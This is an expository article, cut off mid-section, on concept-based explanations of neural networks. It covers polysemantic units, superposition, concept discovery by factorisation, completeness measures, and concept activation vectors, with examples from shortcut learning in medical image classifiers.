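# Concept-based explanations of neural networks and the semantic clarity of units

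## Units, directions and concepts in a neural network

Concept-based explanations describe what a neural network computes in terms that people recognise, such as "stripes" or "hospital watermark". They belong to interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, its parts have no labels, and concept-based explanations supply some. A part often stands for several things, and whether a label fits depends a good deal on whether the part stands for only one.

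A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer's output for a given input is its activation vector, h = (h₁, …, h_d), and each of the d entries is the activation of one neuron. Image networks usually apply the same neuron at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. Averaging over the grid reduces it to a single number. A *unit* is any single number that someone reads from a layer and tries to explain.

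An activation vector h is also a point in a d-dimensional space, so its entries can be studied in combination as well as separately. A *direction* is a vector v in that space. The projection of h onto v (the dot product v·h, if v has length one) measures how strongly the direction is present in h. A neuron is the special case in which v lies along one of the axes.

A *concept* is a property of the input that people recognise and can label, such as an object, a part, a texture or a topic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a broader definition that includes any distinct, reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a word for it. The narrower definition is more useful for explanations, because readers need a word for the concept, but it leaves out anything a network computes that nobody has named.

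### Neurons that respond to several things

Only a few neurons in a neural network come close to responding to a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found some that respond to curves at one orientation and to little else. But neuron 4e:55 of the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether all three share some subtle property, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. The resulting images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

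A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called *polysemantic*, while one that responds to a single concept is *monosemantic*. Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, and they make the network's connections hard to interpret too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between concepts.

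Polysemanticity has at least two causes, which need different remedies. One is that a layer can represent concepts as directions that do not line up with its neurons. For example, if the activations of two neurons are plotted on horizontal and vertical axes, stripes might be an arrow pointing up and to the right, and wheels an arrow pointing up and to the left, at a right angle to the first. The vertical neuron's activation then rises for both concepts, so it is polysemantic, even though two dimensions are enough to represent them separately. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Anyone who knows the direction for stripes can project the activations onto it and measure stripes exactly, without interference from wheels.

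If fur is added as a third concept, the layer's two neurons have to represent three directions in a plane. These cannot all be orthogonal, and the most even arrangement sets them 120 degrees apart, so the projection of one unit vector onto another is −½. An image with only wheels reads 1 along the wheels direction and −½ along the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct result. An image with wheels and fur reads ½ along each of those two directions instead of 1. An image with all three concepts gives the zero vector, as does an image with none of them. Rotating the axes doesn't help, and even the reading along a concept's own direction depends on which other concepts are present. Storing more concepts than a layer has neurons, as directions that are not orthogonal, is called *superposition*.

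*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a network's concepts may lie at an angle to its neurons by distinguishing between kinds of layer. When a function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it sets the neurons' axes apart from other directions and gives some incentive for concepts to line up with them during training. In a language model's residual stream, the running sum to which successive layers add their outputs, the axes are no different from other directions, so there is no reason to expect a concept to lie along one.

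### The toy models

The same researchers showed that training can produce superposition. They built small networks that compress a list x of artificial concepts into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then rebuild the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction the network gives to concept i. In the training data, each concept was absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The error measure weighted some concepts more heavily than others.

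The network had two dimensions for representing five concepts. When every concept was always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

For a version without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises roughly as

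Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. The first sum shrinks when the network represents a concept at full length. The second is interference, and grows when two directions overlap. Without a nonlinear function it never pays to represent more concepts than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance because it deletes negative interference at no cost whenever only one concept is present, and the sparser the data, the more such inputs dominate.

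It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks, as the researchers acknowledged. Large networks at least have room for many directions, because a space of n dimensions holds only n orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. Olah and colleagues also found a suggestive case in InceptionV1, where one neuron detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs.

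But a polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition, because it can have other causes. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give two. Concept directions may lie at an angle to the neurons, and noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, can favour spreading one concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose although the network had enough neurons for every concept. *MonoQPM* (2026) uses a classifier whose features seem polysemantic but whose design rules out superposition as a confounder.

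### Are concepts directions at all?

The drawings above are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. In its strong form, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ Σ αᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction for concept i and αᵢ is the strength of that concept in the input. In the weak form, only some concepts need to correspond to directions.

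A simple check is whether concepts combine by addition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum approximates the vector for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Adding the raw pixels showed no comparable effect.

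The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is almost certainly false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. It also describes a case that gives reason for caution before calling a concept non-linear. Researchers used linear probes (a *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept) to read the board position from a model trained on Othello moves. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which suggests that the model represented the board linearly, by whose piece was on each square rather than by its colour.

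For images, a concept may have several directions. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image networks on changes such as two to three, in four kinds of picture: dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each kind, they paired similar images from either side of the change, subtracted one activation vector from the other, and measured whether the differences pointed the same way more than random pairs did. For two-to-three, the differences passed this test in every network and every kind of picture. When carried over to a different kind of picture, however, the two-to-three direction beat chance in only 46.9% of cases, compared with 18.3% for dry-to-wet and 81.7% for ancient-to-modern. A direction fitted to handwritten digits can therefore work for "three" in digits but fail for fingers, which is a problem for anyone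 who hopes to detect or remove a concept wherever it occurs.

### A skin-lesion classifier and three kinds of explanation

A medical example shows what people want from these explanations. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC archive, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches used to calibrate the camera appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The patches are a *spurious feature* because they predict the label in the training data but should not decide the output.

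The researchers trained a standard image classifier on these data and then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. In a clinic, a sticker beside a melanoma could therefore have led to a missed cancer. Painting artificial skin over the same areas caused no such drop, so the patches caused it, not the loss of what they covered.

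Nauta and colleagues knew which concept to look for, but *concept discovery* methods don't require this. They break a layer's activations over many images into recurring patterns, and a person names each pattern after looking at the images where it is strongest. On the skin classifier, such a method would succeed if one of the patterns matched the patch. *S²COPE* (2026) illustrates the kind of output to expect, although its concepts are generated phrases rather than units of a classifier. Its generator produced the phrases "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" from 29,967 ISIC images without artefact names or patch annotations. Filtering the training images on such phrases and retraining reduced how often an inserted patch overturned a correct malignant diagnosis, from 74.9% to 59.9%, though choosing which phrases to filter on required patch labels.

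*Concept probing* starts from a named concept, such as the patch. Someone who suspects the patch collects images with and without it, runs both sets through the network, and trains a probe on the activations. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is closely related to the probe and is a direction fitted to separate the two sets. A successful probe shows that the layer carries information about patches, but not that the classifier uses it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a probe may pick up a mere correlation. One way round the problem is to insert the artefact deliberately. *ICON decomposition* (2026) audits skin-cancer classifiers for nine artefacts, including band-aids, rulers and two that the experimenters inserted. Comparing a classifier's accuracy with and without an inserted artefact shows how heavily it relies on the shortcut, which gives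 a figure that an audit has to match.

*Model correction* tries to stop the network from using the patch. Nauta and colleagues painted the patches out of the training images and retrained the classifier. Pasted patches still cut sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, though the fall was smaller than before. Other methods modify the trained network itself, by silencing a unit, removing a direction from the activations or changing weights. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies this approach to the ISIC patches, guided by images in which someone has covered the patch with clean skin from elsewhere in the picture. Such changes can cause *collateral damage*. If one unit responds both to blue patches and to bluish pigment in a lesion, silencing it removes some of the medical evidence along with the shortcut.

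### Two halves of clarity

The information any of these methods can get from a unit depends on the unit's *semantic clarity*, the degree to which it responds to one concept and responds whenever that concept is present. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of learned units, combines both requirements by defining an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The first requirement is that the inputs that activate the unit are alike, so that P(concept | unit active) is high for some concept. The second is that inputs with the concept activate the unit, so that P(unit active | concept) is high.

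A unit may activate only for images that contain a concept, yet not activate for all of them. For example, every image that activates an orange-patch unit contains a coloured patch, but the unit doesn't activate for green patches. A unit may also activate for every image that contains a concept and for many others that don't. If a concept is present in 1% of images, and a unit activates for all of those and for 5% of the rest, only about one in six of the images that activate the unit contain the concept.

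Researchers usually look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. This tests whether those inputs share a concept, but not whether the unit responds to other inputs with the same concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this second property on the latents of a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. For each latent, they gave a language model some texts that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts and 23 to a fifth or fewer.

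Poor imitation probably doesn't explain most of the new texts' failures. People who compared the new texts with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable", against 83% of those that did activate it. The failure rate was about 6%, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare latents and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the rate across all latents could well be different.

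If a correction removes only a unit for orange patches, green patches will still mislead the classifier. If the unit responds to both patches and pigment, removing it also disrupts the classifier's use of pigment, and a reader who has seen only the unit's label will expect the wrong outputs.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods for separating a unit's meanings tend to lose *faithfulness* as they gain clarity, meaning that the altered layer preserves the original network's activations and outputs less exactly. A very clear unit could therefore belong to a slightly different network from the one that needs explaining. Some methods also need clear units less than others, since a probe can combine hundreds of polysemantic neurons into one usable direction. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether greater clarity improves discovery, probing and correction.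 The answer may depend on whether they measure agreement with human annotations, a reader's success in predicting the network's outputs, a probe's accuracy on new data, or the removal of a shortcut without loss of anything else.

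## How concept discovery depends on the units it factors

Concept discovery begins with a matrix of activations. Someone runs n images, or pieces of images, through a network and records the activations of one layer's p neurons. This gives a matrix A with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. A discovery method then looks for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

A ≈ UVᵀ.

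Each of the k columns of V is a direction in activation space that serves as a candidate concept. Together, the columns form a *dictionary*, the set of directions from which the method rebuilds activations. Each row of U gives the strengths of the k concepts in one image. To name a concept, a person looks at the images with the highest values in its column of U.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main methods for images all minimise the reconstruction error ‖A − UVᵀ‖² and differ in the constraints they place on U and V. Without a constraint, the problem has infinitely many solutions, because replacing U with UM and V with V(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves UVᵀ unchanged for any invertible k × k matrix M. Two directions that each mix stripes and wheels can therefore fit the activations as well as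 separate directions for stripes and wheels. The constraint determines which of these a method returns and whether polysemantic neurons affect the result.

### ACE: clustering image segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains one class at a time. The researchers took 50 images of a class, such as police vans, and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that textures, parts and whole objects could each appear as a single segment. They resized each segment to the network's input size, filled the area around it with grey, and recorded the activations it produced in a late layer of the image classifier Inception-V3.

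ACE then grouped the segments with k-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. In the factorisation, the centres are the columns of V, and each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a segment belongs to exactly one concept. ACE used 25 clusters, kept the 40 segments closest to each centre, and dropped clusters that came from only a few images. Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments, so at most 1,000 of them became examples of a concept.

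The last step scores each concept's importance with TCAV, which fits a concept activation vector to a cluster's segments and measures the share of the class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball, and nobody had to suspect the jerseys beforehand. The researchers then found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. The clusters also looked coherent to people, who picked the odd segment out of six 99% of the time. But ACE sometimes splits what people would call one concept. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts.

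### CRAFT: factoring crops without negative numbers

A segment of a chainsaw picture may show both the blade and a tree trunk, but k-means assigns it to only one cluster. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction by replacing clustering with *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which allows any non-negative values in U and V. It also used rectangular crops instead of segments, which made the grey filling unnecessary.

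CRAFT starts with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because it aims to explain the network's decisions rather than the human labels. It takes random crops, resizes them, records their activations and averages each channel over the image. The activations must be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then factors the activations A into non-negative matrices U and V by minimising ½‖A − UVᵀ‖². Because concepts can only add to a neuron's activation and can't cancel each other, they tend to resemble parts. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

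If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the tenth of the image crops where the concept is strongest and factors their activations again at an earlier layer to find sub-concepts. It uses an earlier layer because a classifier's late layers merge the activations of images from the same class, which can combine concepts that were separate earlier. In a study, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople saw crops that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts. Each group judged the sub-concept the better fit in about three-quarters of cases.

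To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting class score and mᵢ is the multiplier for concept i, the concept's *total Sobol index* is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

This index is the share of the variation in Y that remains, on average, when every multiplier except mᵢ stays fixed. For example, if Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the coefficient. When concepts interact, the index includes those interactions too. In one case, a ResNet50 classifier labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

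### Orthogonal directions and subspaces

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) requires the columns of V to be orthogonal and of length one. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found. PCA has the smallest reconstruction error for any given k, but it may miss a concept that hardly varies, such as a dog's head when every dog image shows one.

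Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three factorisations on the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, using ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The last column of the table shows how much the directions changed when the researchers repeated the analysis on different subsets of the images.

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths at zero | Change between subsets |
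|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Orthogonal directions | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative entries | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | One concept per input | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

All three give each concept one direction, which is too few for a circular concept such as the days of the week. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept be a subspace with several dimensions, represented by a block of columns in V.

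MCD treats the activations at each position in an image as a separate vector. It writes each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible, then clusters together the vectors that help reconstruct one another. PCA on each cluster gives a basis for a subspace that represents one concept. MCD splits a new activation vector into one component for each concept, plus a remainder outside all the subspaces. The length of a component shows how strongly its concept is present.

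### What happens when the neurons rotate

Suppose an orthogonal matrix R rotates the activations, so that A becomes AR, and the next layer first multiplies its input by Rᵀ to undo the rotation. The network's outputs stay the same, but its neurons change, and a neuron that responded only to stripes may now respond to stripes and wheels. If a discovery method returns the same concepts for both versions of the network, the polysemanticity of the neurons does not affect the method.

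Take any solution U, V for the original activations, and try U with the rotated directions RᵀV on the new ones:

‖AR − U(RᵀV)ᵀ‖ = ‖(A − UVᵀ)R‖ = ‖A − UVᵀ‖.

The fit is exactly as good as before. U hasn't changed either, so a person naming the concepts sees the same images in the same order. The remaining question is whether the rotated solution still satisfies each method's constraint.

K-means restricts only U, so its solution remains valid when the activations are rotated. PCA requires VᵀV to be the identity matrix, and rotation preserves this because (RᵀV)ᵀ(RᵀV) = VᵀRRᵀV = VᵀV. MCD's solution also remains valid, because the same combination rebuilds a vector from others after all of them are rotated. These methods use only distances and angles between activation vectors, which rotation preserves.

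NMF is different, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) helps explain why. If strengths cannot be negative, the activations that a dictionary can rebuild form a cone around its directions. Rotating the cone doesn't violate that constraint, but NMF also requires V ≥ 0, which confines the cone to the region where every neuron's activation is at least zero, and a rotation can move part of the cone outside that region.

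For example, suppose stripes lie along (1, 0) and wheels along (0, 1), so that each concept has its own neuron. NMF can represent both. A rotation of 45 degrees sends stripes to (0.71, 0.71) and wheels to (−0.71, 0.71). K-means and PCA return their earlier results rotated by the same angle, but NMF can no longer represent wheels because of the negative entry. The closest direction it allows is (0, 1), which is the second neuron. An image with only wheels and an image with only stripes both have a component of 0.71 along that direction.

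A layer that ends in a ReLU cannot produce the activation (−0.71, 0.71), but the problem can still arise there, because a concept may lower a neuron's activation without making it negative. If every image of a class activates both neurons at 2, adding wheels could change (2, 2) to (1.29, 2.71). NMF can reconstruct these activations perfectly, but it cannot represent the change as a concept. In layers without a ReLU, NMF may not be usable. For *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models to produce positive activations so that they could apply NMF, which ranked first among the discovery methods they compared.

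### Do discovered concepts inherit polysemanticity?

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, argue that because concept vectors combine neurons, they are "likely to inherit polysemanticity from polysemantic neurons". They don't test this claim but cite an earlier paper on concept discovery by singular value decomposition (SVD), which is essentially PCA without subtracting the average, to support it. SVD finds the same concepts even if the neuron axes are rotated, so the claim is weakest for the method they cite.

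The argument doesn't work in general either, because a combination of polysemantic neurons can be clear. Suppose that cats activate three neurons as (1, 1, 0) and cars activate them as (0, 1, 1), so the middle neuron responds to both. Four images show a cat, a car, both, and neither. NMF with two components has only one exact solution, apart from scaling and order, which is the cat direction and the car direction. O'Mahony and colleagues themselves recovered separate directions for apples and sports from a neuron that responds to both. The survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter also describes earlier work in which combinations of channels represented concepts better than single channels.

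PCA does worse on the same four images. Its first direction is proportional to (1, 2, 1), which responds equally to cats and cars, and its second is proportional to (1, 0, −1), which is positive for cats and negative for cars. PCA can mix concepts even when each has its own neuron, so the middle neuron is not the cause. If stripes lie along (1, 0) and wheels along (0, 1), and one image shows stripes, one shows wheels and one shows both, PCA's first direction is the difference between stripes and wheels, and its second is their sum. This happens because PCA picks the directions with the most variance, which need not correspond to any one concept.

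Vielhaben and colleagues observed something similar in a real network when they compared PCA, MCD, and a version of MCD with orthogonal subspaces on the same neurons, those of one ResNet50 layer. PCA and orthogonal MCD each found only one concept that mattered to the classifier and failed to separate a golden retriever's head from its fur, while unconstrained MCD separated them. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) starts from SVD's orthogonal directions but then refines them to isolate single concepts, which suggests that the original directions were not already clear.

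O'Mahony and colleagues are still right to expect mixed concepts in some cases. The clearest case is when NMF is used and a concept has negative entries, as with the rotated wheels, because the nearest direction NMF can represent may be a polysemantic neuron.

Using too few components can also produce directions that mix concepts, even when every neuron is monosemantic. If three concepts each have their own neuron and never occur together, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With k = 2, k-means has to merge two of the concepts, for instance into a direction proportional to (1, 1, 0). NMF may do the same or leave one concept out, since both options give the same error if the three are equally common.

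Superposition is harder to handle, because a larger k may not help. In the earlier example of three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, PCA can return at most two directions. NMF cannot return all three, because its directions must fit within a right angle. K-means finds all three if each image contains only one concept, but an image with both wheels and fur points in the opposite direction from stripes. K-means needs a new cluster for every such combination, so it quickly becomes impractical.

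Explaining one class at a time probably eases the problem, since the images of one class contain fewer concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues note that the combined dictionaries for all classes usually contain more directions than the layer has neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which follow the same scheme but limit the number of non-zero strengths, can learn such a large dictionary all at once.

### Completeness

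Even if every discovered concept is clear, the set may leave out much of what the network uses. *Completeness* is the degree to which the concepts suffice to reproduce the network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure it by discarding everything about an input except its concept scores. They train a small network to turn these scores back into activations, pass the result through the original network's remaining layers, and define

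completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If a classifier with 50 animal classes is 90% accurate, chance is 2%, and predictions from the concept scores alone are 80% accurate, completeness is (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose output depends on whether an odd number of concepts are present, when each is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the output, so completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. They divide the credit among the concepts by averaging how much each one adds to completeness over all possible orders of adding them.

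MCD needs no additional training when only a linear classifier follows the layer. The score for a class is w·φ + b, where φ is the activation vector, w is the classifier's weight vector for that class, and b is a constant. Since φ is the sum of its concept components and the remainder, the score is the sum of their contributions plus b. Completeness is 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|², where w⊥ is the part of w outside the space that the concepts span. For example, with w = (3, 4) and one concept along the first axis, completeness is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

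Neither definition requires the concepts to be understandable to people. The layer's own neurons are the simplest complete set, since they reproduce every prediction, but they are as polysemantic as before. In the cat and car example, NMF's two clear directions and PCA's two mixed ones span the same plane, so MCD's formula gives both sets the same completeness. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a complete set makes no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. The method may also have mixed ordinary concepts together.

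*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared PCA, NMF and clustering. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, but people had the most trouble recognizing its concepts. Participants matched a highlighted part of an image to one of five concepts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, they were right 37.8% of the time with PCA, 66.3% with clustering and 74.4% with NMF.

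NMF's dependence on the neurons' axes may even have helped here. If a ReLU encourages concepts to line up with neurons, as Elhage and colleagues expect, a constraint based on those axes should help NMF find them. However, *FACE* (2025) warns that NMF's concepts may look meaningful but miss what the network relies on, so it adds a penalty when activations rebuilt from the concepts change the predicted probabilities.

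The number of concepts also matters to a reader. To reach a completeness of 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 146.7 directions with PCA but only 4.8 concepts with MCD. Each MCD concept had an average of 44.2 dimensions, so MCD used roughly 210 dimensions in total, more than PCA did. A 44-dimensional subspace can contain several concepts, and the length of an activation's component in it cannot show which of them is present.

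Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, revise MCD to make its concepts easier to understand. MCD marks a concept's location on a coarse grid, whose blocks often don't match the boundaries of objects. The revision, HU-MCD, first cuts images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects and their parts. It then passes each segment through the classifier with a mask, which largely prevents the surroundings from influencing the activations and avoids ACE's grey filling. HU-MCD keeps MCD's clustering into subspaces and its completeness formula.

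In tests that included human participants, Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD's concepts easier to understand and more faithful than those of earlier methods. They achieved this by giving the clustering step better pieces of the image, without making the classifier's neurons any clearer.

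## How fitted concept directions mix concepts, and what removing them does

Concept probing defines a concept only by the chosen examples, so the fitted direction can pick up anything else that differs between the examples with the concept and those without it.

### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To obtain one for "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, and records one layer's activations for both. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the sign of w·a + b, where a is an activation vector. The boundary between the sets is a hyperplane, and the CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular to the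 boundary and points towards the striped side.

An accurate classifier doesn't show that the network uses stripes. TCAV (short for "testing with CAVs"), which ACE uses to score its clusters, measures whether the output responds to them. Let f(a) be the score for "zebra" that the remaining layers compute from a. The directional derivative

S = lim_{ε→0} [f(a + εw) − f(a)]/ε = ∇f(a)·w

is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8, while a score near 0.5 means that the direction has no consistent effect.

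Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This filters out meaningless directions, but a direction that combines two concepts in the same way every time will pass the test. The score also ignores the size of S. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a concept has almost no effect, its TCAV score can remain unstable even as more examples stabilize the CAV.

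### The Pattern-CAV

A classifier's weights are good for telling two sets apart, but they needn't point from one set to the other. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the regression around. Instead of predicting the label t (1 with the concept, 0 without) from the neurons, they predict each neuron's activation from the label. The slopes form the *Pattern-CAV*:

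p = cov(a, t)/var(t).

With two labels, this equals the mean activation vector of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without.

If one neuron's activations are multiplied by 1,000, a CAV computed as the difference between the means becomes 1,000 times larger along that neuron, because it describes how activations differ when the concept is present. A CAV taken from the weights of an unpenalised logistic classifier describes how to detect the concept, so its weight on that neuron becomes 1,000 times smaller to keep the neuron's contribution to w·a the same.

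Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared both with a known direction. They added an artefact to images, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, and recorded how the activations changed. In the image classifier VGG-16, the cosine between the Pattern-CAV and the average change was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are orthogonal.)

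Pahde and colleagues then tested TCAV on synthetic birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a beak or a wing, and the other parts varied at random. A network has to use the defining part to recognize the class, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 in all three networks, while the classifiers' CAVs gave a smaller distance in two of them.

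Both experiments favour the pattern, but neither is a hard test of it. The researchers added the artefacts or randomised the parts themselves, so the concept was probably unrelated to most other things in the images, whereas natural concepts often occur together.

### When concepts occur together

A small example shows what happens then. Suppose a hospital prints a marker on its chest X-rays, and its patients have pneumonia more often than patients elsewhere. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a real pneumonia classifier that used markers of this kind. Let c be 1 if an image has the marker and 0 if not, and let d do the same for signs of pneumonia. The activation vector is

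a = cu + dv,

where u and v are vectors of length one. Half the images have the marker. Pneumonia is present in 80% of the images with the marker and 20% of those without it.

Suppose first that u and v are orthogonal and that each lies along its own neuron. Both neurons are then monosemantic, and the representation could hardly be cleaner. The mean activation is u + 0.8v with the marker and 0.2v without it, so the Pattern-CAV for the marker is

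p = u + 0.6v.

Its cosine with u is 1/√1.36, or 0.86, an angle of 31 degrees. Pahde and colleagues prove that noise doesn't change the pattern on average if it is independent of the label, but pneumonia isn't independent of the marker here. The 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%.

The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Projecting the four kinds of image onto p gives 0 (neither), 0.6 (pneumonia only), 1 (marker only) and 1.6 (both), so a threshold of 0.8 detects the marker perfectly. But TCAV gives the wrong answer for a network whose score is v·a, which depends on pneumonia and not on the marker. The directional derivative along p is 0.6 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, and the marker appears to raise the network's score every time.

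A linear classifier can do better. With no noise and no penalty, least squares finds w = u, since u·a equals c exactly. But analysts usually add a penalty on large weights. A *ridge* probe minimises the average of (c − w·a − b)² plus λ|w|². In this example, c and d each have variance 0.25 and their covariance is 0.15, which gives

w ∝ u + rv, with r = 0.15λ/(0.04 + 0.25λ).

With λ = 0 the direction is u, with λ = 0.16 it is u + 0.3v, and as λ grows it approaches u + 0.6v, the Pattern-CAV. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the direction of a heavily penalised ridge probe approaches the Pattern-CAV when the two sets of examples are the same size.

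Noise has the same effect as the penalty. If every neuron has independent noise with variance 0.16, unpenalised least squares also returns u + 0.3v. This mixing makes the probe a better detector, because a noisy reading of the marker is easier to interpret if one also knows that the patient has pneumonia. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a classifier could use a cow's horns to predict a grassy background. The mixing becomes a problem when someone treats the detector as a description of the concept.

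### When directions overlap

Now suppose the marker and pneumonia are independent, but their directions overlap, with u·v = 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees). Pneumonia is equally common with and without the marker, so its contribution cancels in the difference of means, and the Pattern-CAV is exactly u.

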